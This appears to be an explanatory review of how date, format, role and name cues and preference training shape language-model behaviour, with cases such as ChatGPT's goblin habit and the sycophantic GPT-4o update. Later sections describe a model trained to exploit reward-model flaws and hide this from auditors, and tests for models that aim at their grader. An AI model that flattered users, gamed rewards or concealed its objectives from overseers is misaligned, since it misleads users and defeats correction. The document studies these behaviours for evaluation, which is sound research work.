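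Five open models often failed this test. Their accuracy was 38 to 51 percentage points lower when the download date matching the question was on the older version than when it was on the newer one. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3% as it switched to the outdated answer. Both conditions contained the same texts and the same two dates, so a general sensitivity to extra text cannot explain the drop. Telling the models not to choose by download date hardly helped, and accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points on a smaller set of pages. The effect was larger with invented facts, so the models did not need to remember the outdated answer. It almost disappeared when both download dates were months after the date in the question.

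In ordinary text, a date close to the one in the question often indicates the right source. That may be why the models relied on it, but Oh and colleagues did not compare training stages. Reasoning before answering cut Qwen3.5-35B's drop in score from 30 to 11 points. The two frontier models in the study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, lost at most about 2 points on the Wikipedia pages. With invented facts, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points at its low reasoning setting, mostly because it added text to correct answers, which then failed exact-match scoring.

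There is less evidence on dates than on identity. The evidence on dates in the system prompt is mainly a disputed test that used one request and a systematic study that found no seasonal pattern. Dates attached to documents produced the strongest effects, but in the most careful of those experiments the effects nearly disappeared in current frontier models. None of the studies isolated the effect of preference training.

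### How much format and wording matter

Since a new date had about the same effect as a reworded system prompt, part of the date effect may be a general sensitivity to small changes in text. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) is the classic measurement of that sensitivity. It changed only capital letters, spacing, separators and the way of numbering options, for instance writing "PASSAGE" instead of "Passage:". Across 53 tasks with ten formats each, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. That model was pretrained but had no preference training, so preference training cannot have caused its sensitivity.

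Some of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when a program scored answers by the probability the model gave each listed option. When another language model judged whether Gemma's written answer was correct, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. Sclar and colleagues also scored answers by the probability of the options, so their largest gaps may partly reflect the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports this explanation. Across 140,000 replies from four models, whether a program could extract an answer from the reply accounted for much of the difference in accuracy between formats.

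An average score can stay stable while individual answers change. People checked a sample of the answers that Hua and colleagues had collected, and only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates. For the other 27%, a model's answer was right with some templates and wrong with others, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. An average score would therefore not reveal a cue that helps some users and harms others.

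More recent models are also sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered multiple-choice questions without changing the right answers. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six benchmarks. "Padding" means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and "added context" includes personas and emotional phrases.

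| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding is the purest test of format in the table because it leaves every word intact, and it barely affected the two commercial models. Typos hurt every model, but they can also make a question harder to read. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of six of the eight models by less than one point, far less than it lowered the reward model's score in reWordBench. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by standardizing the language. The drops are also larger than a typical user would experience because they reflect the worst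 change in each category.

### Whether the user or the assistant said it

Chat models receive a conversation with role tags, hidden markers that label each message as the user's or the assistant's. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, tested whether the label changes how a model uses the same kind of information. In their conversations, the user and the assistant gave conflicting values for a symbol, or conflicting colours for an object, and the user then asked which was right. Each side had the last word equally often. The bias score is

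$$\frac{N_{\text{user}} - N_{\text{assistant}}}{N_{\text{user}} + N_{\text{assistant}}},$$

where the two counts are the number of times the model repeated each side's answer. A score of 0 means no bias, and +0.8 means that the model sided with the user nine times out of ten.

Among 52 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to +0.8. Pretrained models showed no consistent bias, while most instruction-tuned ones favoured the user. GPT-5, Claude 4 and reasoning models showed little or no bias. In a sample of reasoning traces from two open models, the most common approach was to return the latest value, regardless of who gave it.

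Pan and colleagues then tested preference training directly by using DPO to further train instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. Training on either data set increased the bias towards the user in both models, while fine-tuning on worked solutions to reasoning problems reduced it.

This is some of the most direct evidence that ordinary preference data can make a model rely more on a context cue. It fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters of HH-RLHF tended to choose replies that agreed with the user. But UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI, so the effect does not require human raters. The experiment varied the training method along with the data, using DPO for the preference data and imitation for the reasoning data. Nguyen's coin-toss experiment suggests that the data matter more than the method.

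Favouring the user is sometimes reasonable. Users know their own names and budgets better than an assistant does, and Pan and colleagues note that a supportive companion should favour the user, while a fact-checker should favour itself. But in their test, neither the user nor the assistant had any basis for knowing the answer, so the tag alone gave no reason to prefer one value over the other.

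## What has been observed in deployed assistants

Outside researchers can change a prompt and compare the replies, but only the developer of a commercial assistant can inspect the rewards that shaped it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced an odd habit of ChatGPT to one reward.

### The goblin habit

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI searched for verbal tics and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had seen the words a few times. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

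The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that most goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

A prompt that asks for playfulness could explain some of this without any fault in training, so OpenAI examined the rewards. It compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to outputs with either word, and did so in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were.

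OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. In the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, a reward multiplies the odds of a reply by a fixed factor. If a rare word becomes more common by the same factor in both contexts, the policy is behaving as if the reward had applied in both, even if the absolute increases are very different. For example, a tenfold rise might take one context from 1% of replies to 10%, and another from 0.01% to 0.1%. The model had learned to mention goblins, but had hardly learned that the reward depended on the prompt.

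OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit, because developers reuse a model's outputs as demonstrations. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had a Nerdy setting. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex, its coding agent, not to talk about animals or creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

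### A wrong reward and a habit that spread

The reward gave points for a word when it should have rewarded playfulness, so the word was an ordinary spurious cue in the reply. In a separate failure, the policy then used the word in conversations where nobody had asked for playfulness.

The habit spread because ChatGPT disregarded a context that should have limited it. This is the reverse of the December example, in which a model writes short replies because of a context that should not matter. A perfect reward for playfulness might not have stopped ChatGPT from joking with users who had not chosen the Nerdy personality, and preventing the spread would still have left Nerdy users with too many mentions of goblins.

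OpenAI's evidence for the faulty reward is good but incomplete. Outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favored those qualities. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing each creature with a plain word and scoring the outputs again. It also did not report a training run without the reward, or an estimate of how much the reused outputs contributed. It did not explain whether the Nerdy reward came from human choices or from a language model following written instructions, so this may not be a case of learning from human preferences.

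Human raters might prefer particular words, but the evidence is weak. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained version's text and 51.4 times in the instruction-tuned version's. They then recruited people in Africa and Southeast Asia, to resemble the workforce companies often use, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length. Participants chose the abstract with more of the words the tuned model overused 52.4% of the time.

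This preference is statistically significant in a simple test, but that test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between raters and between texts. Its results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 2.4-point lead over an even split could easily be chance. Abstracts with "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, won only 46.6% of their comparisons.

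Prompted by the goblin case, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how habits learned under one system prompt spread to others. It fine-tuned two small open models on replies containing the word "Goblin", always under a single system prompt, and then tested them under different ones. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. After training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which is much closer to Nerdy, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others, so the habit mostly stayed with that prompt. Across 15 prompts and four habits, a habit tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal activations further from their default state.

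On this evidence, the Nerdy habit should have spread less than it did. However, Zhao and colleagues taught the habit through demonstrations, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning. They also found that training one habit without a system prompt can make a later habit spread further, even if the two are unrelated. After a first round of goblin training, the gap for a sycophantic habit fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, and this and OpenAI's reuse of outputs may help explain why the Nerdy habit spread more than expected.

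### Users' names in ChatGPT

OpenAI has also measured how ChatGPT responds to users' first names, a context cue that nobody had reported as a problem. ChatGPT had a first name available in about 15% of chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) took the opening messages of real chats and generated new replies with a different name stored each time. They compared replies for men and women using 15 common American names for each. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini, and sorted the messages into 66 tasks, which covered about a third of use.

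Given the ambiguous request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", ChatGPT suggested electrical and computer engineering projects to "Anthony" 95% of the time, but to "Ashley" only about half the time. Otherwise, it suggested projects for early childhood education. A name carries some statistical information about which meaning is more likely, but a woman studying engineering has no reason to want early childhood education projects, and ChatGPT could have asked which meaning was intended.

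GPT-4o read pairs of replies to the same message without seeing the names. It judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which reply would go to whom. To cancel out chance differences between replies, the researchers subtracted the share of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the share that matched it. The resulting score is zero if names make no difference. GPT-4o's ratings correlated strongly with human ratings for gender (0.86) but less well for race, with a correlation as low as 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names.

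OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports an average score for gender of about 0.1%. Writing a story had the highest score of any task. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the worst model, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The study also found no significant differences in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality in 100,000 random chats with GPT-4o mini.

Harmless differences were more common. The table shows how often GPT-4o attributed a trait to the reply for a female name rather than the reply for a male name. A value of 50% means no difference.

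| Task | Trait | Female-name reply |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice | Friendlier tone | 53.5% |
| Recommend restaurants | More emotive expressions | 52.5% |
| Review a legal document | Less formal, more conversational | 52.4% |
| Provide information and links | Simplified explanations | 52.1% |
| Debug code | Simpler language | 51.0% |

These shifts are small, and GPT-4o's ratings of traits such as simple language agreed only weakly with human ratings. But a user's name is no reason to simplify an explanation of code. When users enter their name in a profile, ChatGPT's hidden instructions tell the model that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests.

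The study also compared models before and after reinforcement learning. On 18 tasks chosen for their bias and a random sample of chats, bias scores fell to about a fifth of their earlier level (slope 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.24). The ratio ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.37 for GPT-4 Turbo. The hiring study's results point in the opposite direction, but they concern job candidates rather than users.

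One example suggests why the scores fell. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" by telling a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony about chromosomes. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. A name has less effect on the answer once a model reliably gets it right, so the scores could have fallen without the model learning to disregard names. Eloundou and colleagues also say that other safeguards, added after fine-tuning on demonstrations, may have contributed. The result therefore shows that the later stage of training as a whole reduced harmful stereotypes, but it does not isolate the effect of human preferences.

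Swapping names keeps the user's message fixed, so the method can't detect whether models respond to differences in how groups write. The study also used common names, so it does not measure how models react to well-known people, as Transluce's tests did.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, feedback from ordinary users helped make ChatGPT worse. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

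OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed the handling of memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical case shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply three points higher. The flattering reply gets the higher total once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the main signal's weight, so changing the weighting alone can reverse the policy's behaviour.

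Thumbs ratings can also reflect differences between users, because each rating covers one reply to one user. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person judges both replies. If cheerful users tend to receive warm replies and also to click thumbs-up, a reward model could learn to favour warmth even if the ratings came from the users' good mood. This is only a possibility, because OpenAI hasn't published how it turned the ratings into a reward. OpenAI's own explanation is that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, which fits the preference for agreement in some public preference data. It also said that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

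The update looked good in offline evaluations, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model. None of the offline evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test had the same flaw as testing a reward model on held-out choices. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it favored much the same thing as the new training signal. The expert testers' doubts were informative because the testers judged by a different standard.

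Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four said that users preferred the update's replies in the A/B test and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics. In a later review, OpenAI found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This agrees with its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

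OpenAI described the model it restored after the withdrawal as more balanced, but the reporters point out that this was a March version, which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. The thumbs signal was new in April, so it can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI has not published a comparison of models trained with and without it.

### What outsiders can check

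The goblin case shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such accounts. Before OpenAI explained the habit, one user tried to reproduce it.

That user's report, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, describes about an hour of tests through OpenAI's API. When asked what it would discuss about fantasy and adventure, neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.5 mentioned a goblin in ten replies. The user took this as evidence that training feedback was not the cause, but OpenAI's explanation soon contradicted that conclusion. Ten replies are too few to find a rare habit. If one reply in 100 contained a goblin, a test of that size would miss it about 90% of the time. The website Arena, which had far more traffic to search, confirmed that newer GPT models used such words more often, but it could not tell why from its data.

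Parts of the names study are easier to repeat. OpenAI can't share users' private messages, but it published the system prompts and the method, which other researchers can apply to the public chat collections the study also used. They can't repeat the comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning because OpenAI has not released the earlier models.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed research and public discussion of eight developers' models and concluded that user reports cannot isolate what happened in training. Many posts omit the prompt or the exact model, and comparable measurements of the newest models are scarce. Even an exact name may not identify which version a user tested. In September 2026, Xiaomi replaced a model with a version less prone to repetition and kept the same name, so identical tests a few days apart could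 have reached different models.

OpenAI also chose what to investigate and publish. Users had already noticed the goblins and the flattery, and both were easy to recognize in a single reply. A reward that made answers slightly shorter for some users, or in some months, would probably go unreported. These cases therefore can't show how common such cues are in deployed assistants.

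## How to test whether learned preferences follow people's reasons

A model can match nearly all of people's choices without ranking replies by what people care about. In the invented data about doctors, a model that always picks the accurate reply and one that always picks the formal reply would make the same choice on 90% of pairs, so a test on ordinary pairs would hardly distinguish them. A test has to vary the reason and the cue separately, so someone first has to establish what the reason was.

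### What people say, what moved them and what they endorse

A rater's "reason" can mean the explanation the rater gives, the feature that influenced the choice, or the consideration the rater would endorse on reflection. A tired rater who chooses between two equally good replies may pick one because it is longer but call it more thorough. On reflection, the rater might agree that length should not count when the content is the same. Developers mostly want a model to follow the considerations people would endorse, but preference data reflect whatever influenced people's choices.

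Psychologists have long doubted the reasons people give when asked to explain their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they explained their choices by nonexistent differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

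Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Wu tried the same trick with preference data. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected reply as the selected one and asked why it was better. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked a reply linking Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which said Lucifer is a planet. The swap came after the choice, so the recorded preferences were still the participants' own. But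 a developer who also collects reasons may get ones that fit whichever reply is shown, even if the participant rejected it.

Some psychologists reply that people notice the swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured pupil size in two experiments with a total of 64 people. Pupils widened after a swap whether or not the person reported it, and participants failed to report swaps they had detected. How often people miss a swap also depends heavily on the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones, so Wu's 91% is not a fixed property of raters. Still, a rater who justifies the wrong reply leaves a false explanation in the data, whether or not they noticed the swap.

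*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) challenges Nisbett and Wilson more directly. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine listed attributes, then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. For the average participant, reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films. Many participants had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices, so they were probably not just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

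The two results are compatible. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of everything that varied, so nobody had to discover an influence for themselves, but in the stocking experiment, position was never listed. Raters' explanations may therefore be a fair guide to how they weigh accuracy against clarity, but a poor guide to whether the date, the layout or the order of the replies influenced them.

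People can endorse a description of their preferences that doesn't help predict what they choose. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a model translate each choice into plain statements about what the person seemed to like, such as emotional depth in films. In one condition, people could confirm or remove each statement. For moral dilemmas, using this feedback made predictions of their other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate. For films it made no measurable difference (−0.7 points), yet people clearly preferred the profiles that included their feedback. They may have confirmed tastes they would like to have, or liked a profile because they had helped to write it.

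### Changing one feature at a time

Explanations can miss a cue, so the next step is to change the cue and see whether the choice changes. This requires a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that differ in only one feature. Most of the tests of names, dates and formats described so far use such pairs. Their main advantage is that they do not depend on anyone's account of their reasons.

A test that edits a contextual cue can mislead when the edit changes more than the cue. For example, moving the date of a question about last-minute Christmas presents from December to June also makes the question odd. The test also covers only cues that somebody thought of, and it will miss a cue that matters only in combination with another if that other cue never appears.

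Changing a date means editing one line, but changing tone or dialect means rewriting the whole text, usually with a language model, which tends to make other changes as well. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for this by rewriting every text twice. They demonstrate the problem with film reviews, misspelling many words only in reviews that began with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel should not affect a review's score. In one example, a reward model gave such a review −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that the initial vowel lowers the score by two points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, so comparing them correctly shows that the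 vowel has no effect.

For a reply $y$ that has the feature, let $\text{Re}(y,0)$ be a rewrite without it and $\text{Re}(y,1)$ a rewrite with it. The estimated effect of the feature on the score $R$ is the average of

$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

The method assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption would fail if shortening a reply removed its caveats but lengthening it did not put them back.

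With this correction, Reber and colleagues found a much smaller effect of length in several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short replies suggested, so part of the reported "length bias" may come from other differences between those replies. However, the method measures only the reward model, and a small effect on its score could still grow when a policy is trained against that model.

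To test for a context cue, a tester has to rewrite the prompt. They could translate a user's message into another dialect and back, then check whether the score gap between the same two replies differs between the two translations.

### Reversed correlations and ties

Another approach changes which features occur together without editing individual texts. Hwang and colleagues did this by swapping the colours of the cubes. Moya and colleagues test language models in a similar way. They train a model to recommend hotels, where the better choice depends on price, distance, star rating and a random term. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, correlate positively with quality in the training data and negatively in the test data.

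In the December example, a model that had learned only the product of date and shortness would be right on 70% of ordinary held-out comparisons and 30% of comparisons in which the two batches' preferences were swapped. Accuracy that far below chance is hard to explain without a cue. A real model would also respond to quality, so its accuracy might fall only from 85% to 75%. That smaller drop could come from reliance on the cue, or the swapped comparisons could simply be harder. Testing the model on a third set, in which the cue is unrelated to the choices, helps to separate these explanations. When several cues reverse together, as in the hotel data, this test does not show which one the model relies on.

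Reversed data are also hard to collect from real choices. The company could select the December comparisons in which people chose the long reply, but in many of them the short reply may have been unusually bad. The selected pairs would then differ from the rest in quality as well as in length.

Ties avoid the question of which reply ought to win. A tie is a pair of replies of equal value that differ only in irrelevant features, so any gap between their scores reflects something that should not count. Moya and colleagues take $N$ ties that played no part in training, calculate the score gap $m_n$ for each, and average the squares:

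$$E_{\text{cf}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n^2.$$

Squaring prevents opposite errors from cancelling. Suppose each tie pairs a short reply with a long one of equal value, and half the ties carry a December date. A model that had learned the December effect would favour the short reply by 0.85 in December and the long one by 0.85 otherwise. The average gap would be zero, but the mean squared gap would be 0.72.

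A model that favoured short replies by 0.85 all year round would also get 0.72. The tester should isolate the effect of the date by scoring each tied pair under both dates and squaring the change in the gap, which gives 2.89 for the first model and zero for the second. Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same but quadruples this measure, so testers should divide it by the mean squared gap on ordinary pairs when comparing models.

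With DPO, the scores are relative to the reference model, so the measure detects only what DPO added to that model's behaviour. If the reference model already favoured short replies in December and DPO didn't change that, every gap on the ties would be zero. The measure is therefore useful for tracing a cue to preference training, but a low value doesn't show that the finished policy is free of the cue.

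Genuine ties are hard to find, and Moya and colleagues do not resolve how to find them. An even split among raters is not enough, because half of them may firmly prefer the short reply and the other half the long one. Adding ties to the training data is also a remedy for reliance on spurious cues.

### Comparing checkpoints

A developer can run any of these tests on successive checkpoints. If changing the date reverses 3% of a model's choices before DPO and 12% after it, something in that stage increased the effect. The cause could be the preferences themselves, or the stage's prompts, learning rate or number of steps. Repeating DPO with the dates shuffled among the comparisons would show whether the link between date and choice was responsible.

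The comparison can mislead if it measures the wrong behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B in stages to exploit flaws in reward models, and then to hide that it was doing so. Automated questioning often got the model to describe its objective before the last stage, but almost never did afterwards. A developer who tracked only these answers would have concluded that the last stage had fixed the problem, but the model still exploited the flaws about as often as before.

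### Methods that name the features

The tests so far require researchers to already suspect a particular cue. Other methods search for possible cues and describe them in words. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, for example, looks for a short list of written principles that a language model can use to reconstruct the choices in a data set.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, convert each reply in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network describes each difference with a few active features from a larger set, here about four out of 32. A language model names each feature from examples, and a regression estimates how much that feature changes a reply's chance of winning. In votes from Chatbot Arena, replies that refused the user's request won 31 percentage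 points less often than others of the same length.

Averaged over seven data sets, these features gave 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. Movva and colleagues also compared the features with 5,000 explanations that annotators had written. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The features are therefore related to the reasons people give, but many of the matches could be due to chance. The researchers note that the features correlate with choices but may not cause them, and that a model can learn a feature whether or not it does.

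Their method would probably miss the December effect, which averages out over the two batches. It represents only the replies, because including the prompt did not improve predictions. It also controls for length by default. Running it separately for each month without that control would reveal the reversal, but only someone who already suspected that the date mattered would think to do this.

Establishing whether a named feature affects a reward model requires an intervention. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares two scored replies and names behaviours that might explain the gap, such as giving a concrete example. Another model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Requiring both changes gives some protection against the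 rewriting problem, because a rewriter that tidied every text would tend to raise both scores, and the explanation would fail.

He and colleagues then trained the explainer to prefer explanations that had passed. Depending on the models involved, 38% to 48% of its explanations passed both checks on new pairs, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without such training. More than half still failed at least one check, however plausible they sounded. The interventions also change only the replies, not the date or other context. For a pair dated in December, an explanation might correctly state that the reward model favors shorter replies but miss that it does so only in December.

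A decoder, which is a small network or just a direction in the model's activations, can estimate what the model has inferred about a user, such as age or education. It can reveal inferences that never appear in the replies, which is useful because models rarely mention a user's identity in their reasoning even when it affects their answers. But finding an inference doesn't show that it affects the replies. For example, a model needs to represent the date to answer questions about the news, whether or not the date also shortens its replies. The forum experiment on educated users addressed this problem by changing the model's estimate directly.

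### Tests for a model that aims at the grader

A model could also behave as people want because it has learned what its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores the model's output in training or testing. Such a model might pass every test that varies names and dates and still change its behaviour when it predicts that the grader will reward something else.

Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, devised a paired test for this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, make two copies of a model and fine-tune them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy reads that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a repeated operation in the programming language Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy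 reads the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks. If $f$ is the feature in question, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The subscripts show which side each party favours. If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points. With a single copy, comprehensions might increase only because the articles primed the model to use them, or because the model inferred that users wanted them too. These explanations are much less likely when the grader and another authority favour opposite sides.

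The researchers checked the measure on models whose leanings they knew. The AI safety organization Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tasks for reward. The mean gap was 86 points for that version and 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned less fully from similar training. In a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively flat. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

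The gap is a relative measure, so a model that gave equal weight to the grader and the developer would score zero, even if it gave both a lot of weight. One set of articles might also be more convincing than the other. Still, the design is a good template for testing any cue that works through a belief, since it changes only the belief and keeps the task the same.

In Anthropic's auditing game, four teams of human investigators searched for an objective that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The model exploited flaws in reward models and concealed this. To replicate it, Sheshadri and colleagues first trained Llama on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring replies higher when they recommend films. They then used DPO to favour replies that exploited as many of these biases as possible, but left five biases out of the DPO data.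 After DPO, the model also exploited the five omitted biases more often, so it had learned something more general than the specific biases in that data.

Indirect questions worked to some extent on the original model. When investigators had it write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases, and when they had it complete a third-person description of an assistant, 11.4% did. Both methods failed almost completely on the replica after its training in concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases. But they already knew what to look for and ran no game with the replica, so they cannot say whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know what to look for.

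### A protocol for the December example

The company that trained its assistant on December comparisons could test its reward model as follows.

1. Collect about 2,000 different questions that have nothing to do with the date, and write a short and a long reply to each, both of them correct.
2. Put each question under a December date and a date from another month, choosing the days at random so that no single day stands for its month.
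3. Record which reply the reward model ranks first under each date.
4. Ask users who have never seen the raters' instruction sheet to choose between the same replies under the same dates, with the order of the replies randomized.
5. Repeat some of the pairs under two dates from the same month, to measure how often choices change for no seasonal reason.

The users in step 4 are essential, because the original raters would again follow the sheet.

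If the reward model had learned the December effect and nothing else, every ranking would reverse and a few dozen questions would be plenty. The larger number is for a weak effect, say one that raises the share of short replies ranked first from 50% to 52%. With different questions for each date, a test that detects this change 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.52\times0.48)}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

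questions per date. Using the same questions under both dates removes the variation between questions. If a share $f$ of the rankings reverses and the net change is $d$, the number of questions is

$$n \approx \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{f}+0.84\sqrt{f-d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}.$$

With $f = 0.10$ and $d = 0.02$, this comes to about 1,960 questions. About 118 rankings should then move towards the short reply in December and 78 away from it. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired choices, divides the difference of 40 by the square root of their total (196). The result is 2.9, well above the threshold of 1.96. The questions have to be different from one another, because sending one question 1,960 times would repeat the main flaw of the "winter break" test.

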